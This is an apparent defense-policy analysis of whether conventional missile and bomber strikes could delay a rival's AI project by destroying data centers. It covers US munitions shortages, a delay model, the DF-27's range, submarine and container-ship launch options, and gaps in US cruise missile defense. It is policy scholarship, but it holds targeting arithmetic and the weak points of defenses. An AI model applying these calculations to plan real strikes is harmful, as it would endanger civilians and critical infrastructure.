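American factories make fewer than 700 Tomahawks and JASSMs a year combined. According to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, recent Tomahawk production was below 200 a year, because the military had ordered an average of only 86 a year for a decade. It ordered nearly 500 JASSMs a year over the same period, and the JASSM factory already seems to be working at its surge rate. Some of these missiles are also committed to allies, since Japan is waiting for 400 Tomahawks and Poland has ordered 821 JASSMs.

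The government is trying to increase missile production. Raytheon, which makes the Tomahawk, has agreed to raise its capacity to more than 1,000 a year, and in August 2026 it won a production contract worth $22.9 billion, as Hill (2026) reported in *US expands Tomahawk production with $23bn contract*. If Raytheon reaches 1,000 a year and JASSM output holds steady, the combined 1,500 missiles a year would cover the hypothetical campaign at 50 percent leakage, but not at 20 percent.

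The Navy asked for 785 Tomahawks in the fiscal 2027 budget, but CSIS expects the first of them to arrive in March 2030 and Tomahawk stocks to return to their prewar level late that year. JASSM stocks should recover within months to a year because so many were already on order. A president who wanted to bomb data centers in 2027 or 2028 would therefore have to rely mostly on missiles that exist or are already in production.

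More money probably won't speed up replenishment much. The Pentagon requested $70.5 billion for munitions in fiscal 2027, including a 188 percent increase for missiles, but experts told Breaking Defense that industry cannot build that much so quickly. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* notes that production agreements like Raytheon's also depend on funding from Congress and on companies investing in factories. The request doesn't cover the whole shortfall because the Pentagon drew it up before the war with Iran, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*.

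GAO found in November that the Pentagon has no overall plan connecting production to what the forces need, and no office with the authority to carry one out, according to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026). A council the Pentagon set up in July 2025 to speed up missile production still had no signed charter sixteen months later.

*The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John 2026) quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who thinks the military needs cheaper precision weapons that ordinary commercial factories can make. It already has one, the LUCAS, a $35,000 copy of an Iranian one-way attack drone. But the LUCAS flies only about 500 miles and carries a 40-pound warhead. The United States could buy 74 of them for the price of one $2.6 million Tomahawk. They would help wear down defenses, but they could not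 reach the western hubs from a safe distance offshore.

### The competing demand from a war over Taiwan

American planners bought most of these missiles for a possible war over Taiwan, and thought the stocks were too small even before the war with Iran. In war games that CSIS described in 2023, American forces typically used about 4,000 JASSMs and 400 Tomahawks in three weeks. The whole JASSM stock is now well below 4,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions* says the target list for a war with China could be ten times as long as the one for Iran.

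A strike on Chinese data centers might well start a war over Taiwan, so planners couldn't treat the two needs for missiles as separate. If they fired 1,190 missiles at data centers, they would have that many fewer to use against ships crossing the Taiwan Strait, and China would know this. It is hard to imagine a commander in the Pacific putting data centers ahead of ships in the first week of an invasion, since the ships would be an immediate threat and a training run would not be one until the next year. In theory, though, destroying AI compute could be worth more than sinking ships.

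The Pentagon moved weapons stored in Asia and Europe to the Middle East in 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). According to a November CSIS update quoted in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), the United States has enough munitions to fight Iran again, but there is "great concern" about a war with China.

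China's stocks are less well known. CSIS says only that China has "thousands of missiles" that threaten American and allied forces in the region. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China estimated that the rocket force, the branch that operates the country's land-based missiles, had about 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, plus 400 ground-launched cruise missiles. China doesn't publish its production, but it has used none of these missiles in a war, whereas the United States has depleted its own stocks. The Chinese missiles can't reach the continental United States from China, so China would use them against the airfields and ships from which the United States would launch its strikes.

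### How much delay the strikes would buy

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a 2026 quantitative model, is the most direct attempt to estimate how long strikes could hold back an AI project. It first sets the level of "effective compute" a developer would need to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective compute accounts for both chips and better algorithms, so if a new method halves the calculations needed to train a model, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

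The model then projects each country's compute and the pace of algorithmic progress, which depends on compute because researchers need chips for experiments. Finally, it removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the milestone. The scenarios vary the share destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether the strikes continue, and whether the defender's government gives the surviving chips to its leading AI project.

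Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute in one wave has little effect. Even so, one estimate is that the attacker would need to hit several dozen data centers and supply-chain sites, each of which could contain several buildings.

China's official figures put AI capacity growth at 146 percent a year, which multiplies capacity by 2.46 annually. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of that capacity and construction continued on schedule, China would regain its original capacity in under nine months. Two years after the strike, it would have 5.2 times its original capacity instead of 6.1 times, a delay of about two months. The effect is small because most of the chips China would have by then would be added after the strike.

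The same logic supports attacking chip factories, which raises the maximum delay nearly tenfold in the model. Fewer than about ten factories make or package the most advanced chips. But an attack causes less delay as the developer gets close to its goal, because most of the chips it needs are already installed. Governments are also most likely to consider such an attack at that stage, when they have evidence that the AI is dangerous. The United States faces the further problem that many of the factories are in Taiwan.

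In the sustained case, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever the defender adds each month. This works much better, but it doesn't stop the project. The defender's compute stays at a tenth of what it would have been, so it still grows at the same rate from a lower base. At China's official growth rate, the defender would be about two and a half years behind in hardware. In all of the model's cases, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed superintelligence by no more than three years.

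The defender can also recover some of the loss by reallocating chips. Suppose the leading project uses 20 percent of a country's compute and a strike destroys 70 percent of the total. If the government then gives the project 90 percent of what is left, the project has 27 percent of the original total, more than before the attack. In the model, such centralization nearly offsets the effect of a combined strike on data centers and chip factories.

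### Which assumptions matter most

The results assume that software progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and that China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14 to 9 percent by the time of the strike. They also assume that the defender keeps building at its planned pace while under attack, and that the attacker can destroy whatever share of the compute the scenario calls for.

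The assumption about construction favors the defender. Private investors would probably stop building, as the author acknowledges, and the government would have to take over. Workers, transformers and imported chips might also not arrive. If construction fell to half its planned pace after a 90 percent strike, China would need about 14 months instead of nine to regain its original capacity, and at a quarter of the planned pace it would need 20. A single wave might delay China longer than the model estimates, though still by less than two years unless construction nearly stops.

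The assumption about the attacker is weaker, especially in the sustained case, because the attacker has to find 90 percent of the new compute every month in order to destroy it. The sites that Epoch AI tracks hold about 46 percent of the world's AI compute and a smaller share of China's. An intelligence service would find more, but a defender under attack would also start hiding chips in smaller buildings. The table shows how far a country's hardware would fall behind if the attacker kept destroying a given share of its compute, again at China's official growth rate.

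| Share destroyed, continuously | Hardware delay |
| --- | --- |
| 46% | 8 months |
| 70% | 16 months |
| 90% | 31 months |
| 99% | 61 months |

Most of the delay comes from hitting the smaller and better hidden sites at the end of the target list. An attacker who could reliably hit every big campus and nothing else would have to keep up a war for years to stay eight to sixteen months ahead. This simple calculation leaves out slower algorithmic progress, which would lengthen the delays, and centralization, which would shorten them. It also assumes that growth continues at 146 percent a year. If growth slowed, destroyed chips would take longer to replace, so strikes would cause longer delays.

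### What repetition needs besides missiles

Good damage assessment reduces the number of missiles an attacker needs. If a building needs one hit and each missile has a 40 percent chance of scoring it, an attacker that can't see the results has to fire six to be about 95 percent sure of a hit. One that can check after every shot and stop once it succeeds needs about two and a half on average, less than half as many.

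An attacker could often tell whether a data center was running, because satellites can show a collapsed roof and a working site gives off a lot of heat. It would have more trouble telling whether an idle site's chips were destroyed, waiting for power, or already on trucks to another province. Checking also takes time, which the defender can use to move the chips.

The attacker also needs launchers that survive. The Navy's three remaining guided-missile submarines, all converted Ohio-class boats, can together carry up to 462 Tomahawks. In a wave of 1,190, other ships would have to carry the remaining 728. CSIS estimates that a destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61. At 30 each, the wave would need about 24 of these ships, all within range of China's interior at the same time. After firing, they would have to reload in a port, which China may have hit by then.

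If those ships and submarines survived and could return every two months, they could fire about 7,000 missiles a year, ten times what the factories make. Over years, missile production would therefore limit the campaign more than the number of launch tubes would, although launch tubes would be the tighter limit in the first week.

Suppressing the defenses would do the most to relieve the missile shortage, because the United States could then switch to guided bombs, as it did over Iran, and it has large numbers of them. With no defenses in the way, striking the thirty campuses would take about 590 bombs of 1,000 pounds each, or 37 bomber flights carrying 16 bombs apiece. Each bomb costs less than $100,000 with its guidance kit, so the total would be under $60 million, compared with $3.1 billion for missiles if half of them got through the defenses.

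But the bombers would have to fly freely over China more than once. Between strikes, China could repair radars and bring in air defense batteries from other regions, so the attacker would have to keep hitting the defenses as well as the data centers. According to the November CSIS update, it is doubtful that the United States could achieve air superiority against China. Fletcher (2026) writes in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* that the shortage of long-range missiles may force American units to rely on weapons with ranges under 300 miles. Aircraft would have to be deep inside China to hit data centers in the west of the country with those weapons.

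A long campaign also uses up defensive missiles, because the enemy fires back at the attacker's bases. The United States used more than 150 interceptors from THAAD, its high-altitude missile defense system, in the June 2025 war alone. By November 2026 it had used about two-thirds of its prewar Patriot interceptors and half of its THAAD interceptors, according to J News Network's account of the CSIS update. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that President Trump called off a major attack on Iran in July 2026 because of an interceptor shortage. China has far more missiles to fire at American bases than Iran does, so the United States might run short of interceptors and have to stop striking data centers while it still had plenty of Tomahawks.

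## China's conventional options against the continental United States

China built its conventional missiles for a war in the western Pacific, and nearly all of them fall far short of the American mainland. Its intermediate-range missile, the DF-26, flies 3,000 to 4,000 kilometers, enough to reach Guam but not Hawaii. The contiguous United States is about 7,000 kilometers from China at the closest point. To hit a data center there, China needs either a missile that can cross the Pacific or a submarine, ship or aircraft to carry a shorter-range missile most of the way.

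The Department of War judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (roughly 2,800 to 3,700 kilometers) of China's mainland. It links this limit to the reach of China's sensors and command networks, which matters most against moving ships. Data centers are fixed targets, so the range of China's weapons is the bigger problem.

### The DF-27

The DF-27 is the only Chinese conventional weapon that might reach the contiguous states from China. In December 2025 the Department of War listed it as a fielded conventional missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers and anti-ship and land-attack versions. The department classed it as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a category that usually starts at 5,500 kilometers. *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) states that China is the first country publicly assessed to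 have an operational ICBM with a conventional warhead.

Official estimates changed quickly. The Pentagon's 2021 and 2022 reports described the DF-27 as still in development. In October 2023, officials said only that China might be exploring conventional intercontinental-range missiles, according to TWZ's *China May Acquire Conventionally Armed ICBMs*. The 2024 report said the DF-27 might carry a hypersonic glide weapon, as well as conventional or nuclear warheads.

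The most recent official description is more modest than the December 2025 one. In March 2026 the general in charge of defending North America told the Senate that China "has begun to field" a conventional ICBM with a glider and enough range to strike Alaska (Guillot 2026, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*). He didn't name the missile, but only the DF-27 fits. He also didn't mention the contiguous states, which is notable because he is responsible for defending them. His omission of Hawaii means little, because another command is responsible for it.

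The 8,000-kilometer figure is also doubtful because the Pentagon's estimate for the DF-27, 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, may describe the missile's class rather than its measured performance. According to the 2022 report, which Erickson quotes, Chinese official writings define "long-range" missiles by those same limits. The DF-27's true range could be anywhere between them.

The table shows the difference this makes. It gives rounded great-circle distances from the nearest point in China to each region.

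| Region | Distance (km) | Within 8,000 km? | Within 10,000 km? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southern Alaska | 4,700 | yes | yes |
| Hawaii | 6,600 | yes | yes |
| Washington and Oregon | 7,000–7,400 | yes | yes |
| Northern California | 7,800 | barely | yes |
| Nebraska and Iowa | 8,900 | no | yes |
| Northern Indiana | 9,100 | no | yes |
| Central Ohio | 9,300 | no | yes |
| Interior Texas | 9,500–9,700 | no | yes |
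| Northern Virginia | 9,600 | no | yes |
| Western Tennessee | 9,700 | no | yes |
| Northern Georgia | 10,000 | no | barely |

Even at its full estimated range, the DF-27 would reach only the northwestern corner of the contiguous states, as The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* also notes. That corner has many cloud data centers, built there for the cheap hydropower. But the five largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks are all out of range, as are the 37 it tracks in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa.

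The table also shows a best case for the missile's reach, because it assumes a launch from China's far north or northeast, beside the Russian border. A DF-27 fired from near Beijing would fall 700 kilometers short of Seattle, which is about 8,700 kilometers away.

### What a 10,000-kilometer missile would change

An extra 2,000 kilometers of range would bring nearly every important American AI region within reach. China would still have to launch from the far north or northeast, since Iowa is about 10,400 kilometers from Beijing. A missile with a range of about 11,600 kilometers could hit every region in the table from the Beijing area.

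China can already build rockets that fly far enough to reach the continental United States. In September 2024 it fired an unarmed DF-31B, a missile that normally carries nuclear warheads, about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific. TWZ reports that China has also tested a glider that a large rocket sends part of the way around the Earth, giving it worldwide range, and that this system could carry a conventional payload.

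Accuracy is harder to achieve. An error of a hundredth of a degree in a missile's direction puts it about 1.4 kilometers off course after 8,000 kilometers. A nuclear warhead might still destroy its target, but a conventional one would miss the campus. A conventional missile therefore has to correct its course near the end of its flight. The anti-ship DF-27 must be able to do this if it works, because ships move. A building is an easier target. Erickson notes that such weapons may have to slow down as they approach, because at very high speed the hot gas around them can interfere with guidance and communications.

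### How many DF-27s would it take?

China hasn't published how many DF-27s it has, and no official American count is public. *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency Lt. Gen. James Adams* lists 400 Chinese ICBMs in 2025, the same as in 2024, and 550 intermediate-range missiles, up by 50, but it is unclear which total includes the DF-27. Korda (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's count of launchers may include unfinished ones.

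This estimate generously assumes that all 50 of the new intermediate-range missiles are DF-27s. With the 90 percent reliability and 90 percent accuracy assumed earlier, and no interceptions, about 40 would hit, enough to wreck two campuses at 16 hits each. If one hit could idle a site, 50 missiles could idle a few dozen, but the northwest probably does not have that many large AI sites. The size of the DF-27's conventional warhead is unknown.

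Cost wouldn't necessarily rule out a DF-27 strike. If a DF-27 cost as much as an American Dark Eagle, about $39 million, the 20 missiles needed for 16 hits would cost $780 million, compared with about $7 billion for an average site in Epoch AI's data.

The stronger objection is that China would have better uses for its first 50 weapons. In a war over Taiwan, it would want to hit aircraft carriers, the naval base in Hawaii and airfields in Alaska, because those strikes would affect the fighting within days, unlike a strike on a data center in Oregon.

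A 2004 Chinese military text cited by TWZ suggests a smaller role for such missiles. It recommends firing conventional long-range missiles at enemy territory as a "warning strike" to persuade a powerful enemy to limit its intervention. A few missiles might be enough for that, and a famous AI company's data center would be a plausible target. Hitting one site once is the least demanding of the three levels of ambition.

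### Conventional or nuclear?

American satellites and radars can detect and track a missile but can't identify the type of warhead it carries. A missile from China would reach Oregon in about half an hour, so the president would have to decide on a response within that time or wait to find out what the warhead was. The United States also reserves the right to answer a sufficiently severe non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so even a strike known to be conventional could still draw a nuclear response.

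The United States once considered putting conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched Trident missiles, which carry nuclear warheads. Congress canceled the plan because an adversary might mistake a conventional Trident for a nuclear one and respond with nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Budget Office, as cited by TWZ, the United States has since generally kept separate types of missiles for conventional and nuclear warheads. China has not done so, and crews can reportedly swap a conventional warhead on its DF-26 missile for a nuclear one.

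In early December 2025, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney remarked that China lacked recognizably non-nuclear missiles that could reach the continental United States. Two weeks later, the Pentagon report listed the DF-27 as a fielded conventional weapon. Delaney's point still stands because China lacks a way to show that a DF-27 isn't nuclear. The 2024 report had said the missile might also have a nuclear version, and an American officer watching one on radar couldn't tell which version it was.

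Geography adds to the confusion because the part of the contiguous United States that the DF-27 might reach includes a base for nuclear missile submarines in Washington State and nuclear missile silos in Montana. A glider can also change course, so American officers might not know until late in its flight whether it was heading for a data center or a silo. Chinese officers would have the same problem with American gliders.

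A mistaken nuclear response is still unlikely if China fires only two or three missiles. An attacker trying to destroy the American nuclear arsenal would fire far more, and American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate, so the president could wait for the impact. Waiting would be much harder with 40 missiles in the air. A salvo large enough to wreck several campuses could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war, but if China fired few enough missiles to make the attack look like a warning, they would barely damage a large campus.

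Advance notice of an attack might help in theory, but it would give the defenders time to prepare, and Washington would have little reason to believe what Beijing said about the warheads. China told the United States about its September 2024 test beforehand, but it has refused to set up a regular system for such notices.

### Submarines and surface ships

Cruise missiles avoid most of this ambiguity, since China isn't known to have nuclear ones, but they have to be launched from much closer to the United States. Chinese ground-launched cruise missiles fly 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers, according to the Department of War. If a naval version flies as far, a submarine 500 kilometers off California could hit targets 1,000 to 1,500 kilometers inland. That covers the western states but not interior Texas, about 1,600 kilometers from the California coast, or Iowa, about 2,300 kilometers from it.

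China apparently can't yet fire conventional cruise missiles at the continental United States from ships or submarines. The December 2025 list of fielded conventional weapons contains no land-attack missile for either. The omission alone is weak evidence, because Korda points out that the 2025 report left out many older assessments that the Pentagon still holds. But Guillot also describes the threat as a future one. He expects China to have conventional cruise missiles that it can fire at North America from the sea and the air "in the coming years", and he names a new class of submarine, the Shang III, as one of the launchers.

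The main obstacle is the width of the Pacific. A submarine traveling at 20 kilometers an hour, slow enough to stay fairly quiet, needs about three weeks to cover 10,000 kilometers. To get within range of Ohio, Tennessee or Georgia, it would have to go on to the Atlantic or the Gulf of Mexico. The route around South America or Africa is more than 20,000 kilometers, or about six weeks each way. The Arctic route is shorter. China sent a record five research vessels to the Arctic in 2025, and Guillot thinks they were probably sent partly to prepare for military deployments.

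A navy with enough practice can make long voyages like these, as Russia did in 2025 when it sent cruise missile submarines on lengthy deployments in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. China has much less experience operating so far from home.

China doesn't publish how many missiles a Shang III carries. American attack submarines have 12 vertical tubes, and the lengthened ones will carry 40 Tomahawks, so 24 is a reasonable guess. If China had eight of these submarines and kept three near the United States, those three would carry 72 missiles. Wrecking one campus took 40 missiles in the earlier calculation, which assumed that half got through, so 72 would be enough for one campus and most of a second. All eight submarines would carry 192, not quite enough for five campuses.

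Surface ships carry more missiles. China's largest destroyer, the Type 055, has 112 launch cells. If half held land-attack missiles and the rest held defensive weapons, one destroyer could attack one campus and have 16 land-attack missiles left. But satellites and patrol aircraft can follow a destroyer across the ocean, so in wartime it would probably never arrive.

Before a war, Chinese warships could legally sail to international waters off California, and Guillot says that Chinese ships and long-range aircraft are deploying far from home more often. A naval strike is therefore most dangerous as a surprise attack that opens a war. Even then, the United States would notice an unusual group of Chinese warships approaching its coast and could send its own ships to shadow them.

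Few of these ships or submarines would fire a second salvo. Launching missiles gives away a submarine's position, and China has no naval base in the Americas. The submarine would have to return to China to reload and then cross the Pacific again, spending at least six more weeks at sea while the US Navy hunted for it. If it had a 50 percent chance of surviving each crossing (an invented figure), it would have a one in four chance of returning to fire again. American submarines can reload at Guam, as long as the port survives.

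### Bombers, present and planned

China's only long-range bomber is the H-6, which is derived from a 1950s Soviet design. The Department of War puts its combat radius at about 3,500 kilometers and its total reach with land-attack missiles at 4,000 to 5,500 kilometers. That is enough to reach parts of Alaska, but at least 1,500 kilometers short of Washington State. One version, the H-6N, can refuel in the air. To get a group of H-6Ns within range of the contiguous states, China would have to send tankers far out over the North Pacific, and neither the tankers nor the bombers are stealthy.

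Chinese bombers would have a shorter flight if they took off from Russia. Its far northeast is about 4,000 kilometers from Washington State, so an H-6 flying from there could in principle reach the American northwest, though not the Midwest. Chinese and Russian bombers patrolled together near Alaska for the first time in July 2024. But Russia would have to join an attack on the American homeland, or at least allow one from its territory. The Department of War says the two countries still distrust each other and remain unwilling to form an alliance with mutual security guarantees.

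China is also developing a stealth bomber, probably called the H-20. In its December 2024 report, the Pentagon expected the bomber to have a range of more than 10,000 kilometers and said it might not appear until the 2030s, according to Zhao in *China's H-20 long-range stealth bomber will not appear until the 2030s*.

A bomber cannot strike as far away as a missile with the same range, because it has to fly back. An H-20 that flew 5,000 kilometers out and launched a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 kilometers could just reach Washington State. To hit northern Indiana, more than 9,000 kilometers away, it would need to refuel in flight. China would therefore need many tankers as well as the new bomber, and safe airspace for them to fly in.

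### Missiles in shipping containers

A navy could also carry cruise missiles on a cargo ship, in launchers that look like shipping containers. Russian arms makers have advertised such a system since about 2010. In December 2025, photographs appeared to show a Chinese cargo ship in Shanghai with about 60 launch cells in containers on its deck. It isn't clear whether these were working weapons. The Pentagon's list of fielded Chinese weapons, published the same month, doesn't include any such launchers.

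A cargo ship could carry missiles across the ocean as ordinary trade, since Chinese goods arrive in American ports every day. It could also enter the Atlantic or the Gulf of Mexico without attracting much attention, which would put the largest AI campuses within range. A ship carrying 60 missiles would have enough to attack one and a half campuses. Attacking thirty campuses would take 1,190 missiles, or about 20 such ships.

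The plan would be hard to keep secret. One ship might escape notice, but 20 ships, with their crews and the people who loaded them, would give American intelligence many chances to discover it. If the United States found one before the attack, China would face a crisis without having gained anything. The trick would also work only once, because the United States and its allies could then treat every Chinese merchant ship as a possible warship, and China depends heavily on trade by sea. A 1907 treaty also requires merchant ships converted for war to carry a warship's markings, which would reveal the disguise.

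A government willing to run these risks might do better with drones launched from nearby or sabotage teams, which need far less equipment.

### Which limits will last

The width of the Pacific and the location of the American sites won't change. An American submarine off Shanghai and a Chinese submarine off California could hit targets about equally far inland. But three of China's eight computing hubs are on or near the coast, while most of the largest American campuses are closer to the Atlantic or the Gulf than to the Pacific.

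China lacks bases near the continental United States for political as well as geographic reasons, and this seems unlikely to change. To match American access to Japan, the Philippines and Guam, China would need a country in the Western Hemisphere to host its forces. When the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, the United States imposed a naval blockade and came close to nuclear war. It would probably not allow a similar Chinese deployment.

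China could overcome its limits on missile range and numbers much sooner. It already has rockets that fly 11,000 kilometers and has apparently worked out how to guide conventional warheads over long distances, and combining the two might take only a few years. If Guillot is right, China may have cruise missiles on submarines at about the same time, and the H-20 may follow in the 2030s. Corruption could slow all of these programs. The Department of War describes investigations across most of China's defense industry, including the makers of its rockets and missiles.

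China currently has an unknown number of DF-27 missiles that may reach Oregon, while the United States has 20 stealth bombers that can reach any Chinese hub and thousands of cruise missiles that can reach the nearer ones. In late 2026, China would have a better chance of interrupting an AI project in Texas or Ohio with cyberattacks than with conventional strikes. The Department of War says that Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt an American natural gas pipeline for days to weeks, which would hurt any campus that runs on its own gas power plant.

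A longer-range DF-27 would bring those campuses within reach of missiles too, but it would also make a conventional strike easier to mistake for a nuclear one. More American nuclear bases would be within range, along with Washington, D.C., and American officers would still have about half an hour to judge whether the incoming warheads were nuclear.

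## American defenses against cruise missiles and drones

If a Russian or Chinese submarine got close enough to fire cruise missiles at an American data center, the United States would have little ability to stop them. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, said in April 2026 that the country has "no defense" against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). He was defending a $17 billion budget request, so he had a reason to make American defenses sound weak, and American fighters can shoot down a cruise missile if someone tells them where it is. But nobody at the hearing disputed his basic claim, and the reasons for it are mostly physical.

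### A system for North Korean missiles and Soviet bombers

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that can destroy a long-range missile's warhead in space, but they can't engage cruise missiles, which never leave the atmosphere. Berkowitz described this defense as a single layer designed against a small attack from North Korea. If crews fired four interceptors at each warhead, they could engage 11 warheads.

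NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace, was originally meant to shoot down Soviet bombers coming over the Arctic. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it also had to watch for hijacked airliners. Its commander, Guillot, reports that its aircraft intercepted long-range Russian planes 16 times in 2025. They responded much more often to unauthorized aircraft around Washington and other restricted areas, taking off to meet them 77 times and diverting from airborne patrols 136 times.

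The United States has defenses against cruise missiles, such as the Patriot, but it bought them mainly to protect forces and allies abroad. According to CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America*, it relied mostly on the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect the homeland.

The first difficulty is detection, because low-flying missiles stay below a ground radar's horizon until they are close. Small drones are even harder to detect because they fly low and slowly, can hover, and look much like birds or swaying trees to a sensor.

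### The 2021 study of a nationwide defense

In 2021, the Congressional Budget Office estimated what it would take to protect the contiguous United States from cruise missiles. The defenses it considered combined radars with surface-to-air missiles and fighters on alert at airfields. The choice of radar mattered most, because a higher radar can detect missiles farther over the horizon.

The table gives the number of radar stations CBO thought necessary for an unbroken perimeter, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021). The horizon distances come from the formula used earlier for Chinese radars, applied to a missile flying at 300 feet.

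| Radar platform | Radar height (feet) | Horizon (km) | Stations needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground tower | 700 | 100 | 150 |
| Tethered balloon | 10,000 | 270 | 50 |
| Radar aircraft | 30,000 | 430 | 31 |
| High-altitude drone | 60,000 | 600 | 23 |

The number of stations needed falls almost exactly in proportion as the radar horizon lengthens. But because aircraft have to land, keeping 31 radar aircraft in the air around the clock takes a fleet of 124, and keeping 23 drones up takes 64. CBO's other option was 78 radar satellites.

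The cheap ground towers would give very little warning. A missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 100 kilometers in under seven minutes and 430 kilometers in about 29. A fighter that needs ten minutes to take off and then flies at 1,200 kilometers an hour could reach a missile up to 380 kilometers away with 29 minutes' warning, but with seven it would still be on the ground. Fighters would have more time to defend an inland target, about 37 extra minutes for western Tennessee, but only if another radar tracked the missile after it crossed the coast.

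CBO estimated that the cheapest workable combinations would cost $75 billion to $180 billion to buy and operate for 20 years. The most expensive would cost $465 billion. Most of that was probably for operation, since the highest annual operating cost, $18 billion, comes to $360 billion over 20 years. Defending Alaska, Hawaii and the territories would cost extra.

Even then, the system might not work well. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* points out that American skies are full of civilian aircraft, so defenders would have to identify a target before firing, with very little time to do it. An attacker could also overwhelm the defenses at one place with enough missiles, or use an easier method, such as a truck bomb or a ballistic missile. CBO left it to Congress to decide whether the risk justified the price. Tom Karako, a missile defense specialist at CSIS,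 said, "We're not going to be able to defend every acre of North America." He wanted a stronger defense of a short list of political, military and economic centers.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered what became Golden Dome, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026) describes as an integrated air and missile defense system for the homeland. It is supposed to defend against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles as well as drones. The Pentagon has kept most of the design secret. Guillot has described a cruise missile defense network of satellites that track moving aircraft, land-based over-the-horizon radars, and fighters, according to his command's magazine, The Watch (2025).

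General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome program, plans to build it in two stages. The first, due in 2028, links existing weapons and sensors. It gives priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and against "decapitation", meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The second adds newer technology such as lasers by 2035.

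Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, says the office has committed all of it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a spending bill in the Senate without the other party's votes. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that the reconciliation money was unlikely to come. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that Senate appropriators have since proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget, which would bring the total to a little over half the request. They also want an independent cost estimate.

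Officials disagree about how much the delay matters. Guetlein warned in August that uncertain funding put the program at risk. In mid-November Holmes said she was "not concerned" about the stopgap law then funding the government. A week later the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next stopgap, saying the program could not otherwise continue production it had already started (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The current funding runs out on December 11.

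Estimates of the total cost are even further apart. Guetlein says $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) says about $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that does roughly what the president ordered. The two estimates are for different systems, since CBO had to invent a design because the Pentagon refused to brief it. Guetlein objects that CBO extrapolated from past programs, Defense One (2026) reported, and his office says he hopes to save money with AI and existing technology.

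The largest expense in CBO's design is a fleet of 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which accounts for about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. The fleet could engage only ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. The rest of the system would still cost around $300 billion to buy, well above Guetlein's figure. Guetlein has told Congress he won't produce space interceptors that hit missiles just after launch if they prove unaffordable, according to Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026).

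The orbiting interceptors would not protect a data center from cruise missiles, because CBO designed that layer for long-range ballistic missiles and hypersonic gliders. The relevant defense is a set of 35 regional sites with Patriot and other interceptors, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. If each site relied on a ground radar with a 42-kilometer horizon, all 35 would cover about 2.4 percent of the contiguous United States against low-flying missiles. Aircraft or satellites could greatly extend that coverage by guiding interceptors to targets beyond the horizon, so sensors are again the most important thing to buy.

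Tests so far provide little evidence of whether any of this will work. Holmes says the command system passed several "with flying colors", but the office has released few details. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. GAO (2026) reviewed the satellites meant to track missiles, identified risks to their delivery and made six recommendations. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon accepted five and part of the sixth, though the agency building the satellites disputed many of the specifics.

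### Guarding the country or guarding a list

At the April hearing, Senator Angus King asked what it costs to defend Guam and was told about $3.5 billion. He then asked whether Golden Dome could protect the whole country the same way. Guetlein said its budget was enough to protect the homeland and that the system would cover the entire country, including Alaska and Hawaii. He said that guarding one jewel in a museum takes a lot of equipment around that jewel, while someone guarding the whole museum can secure the perimeter instead. King later calculated that Golden Dome's budget could defend 50 places at Guam's price.

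An area defense along the national perimeter is vulnerable to an attacker who concentrates a salvo at one point. Suppose the United States spreads 1,000 interceptors evenly around a perimeter of 14,000 kilometers, and each can reach 100 kilometers to either side. Only about 14 of them could engage a salvo that crosses at one point. Dividing the same 1,000 interceptors among thirty campuses would give each campus 33. Fighters and long-range interceptors reduce this disadvantage because they can cover more than one stretch of border. Area defense also gives some protection to sites that planners did not think to defend individually.

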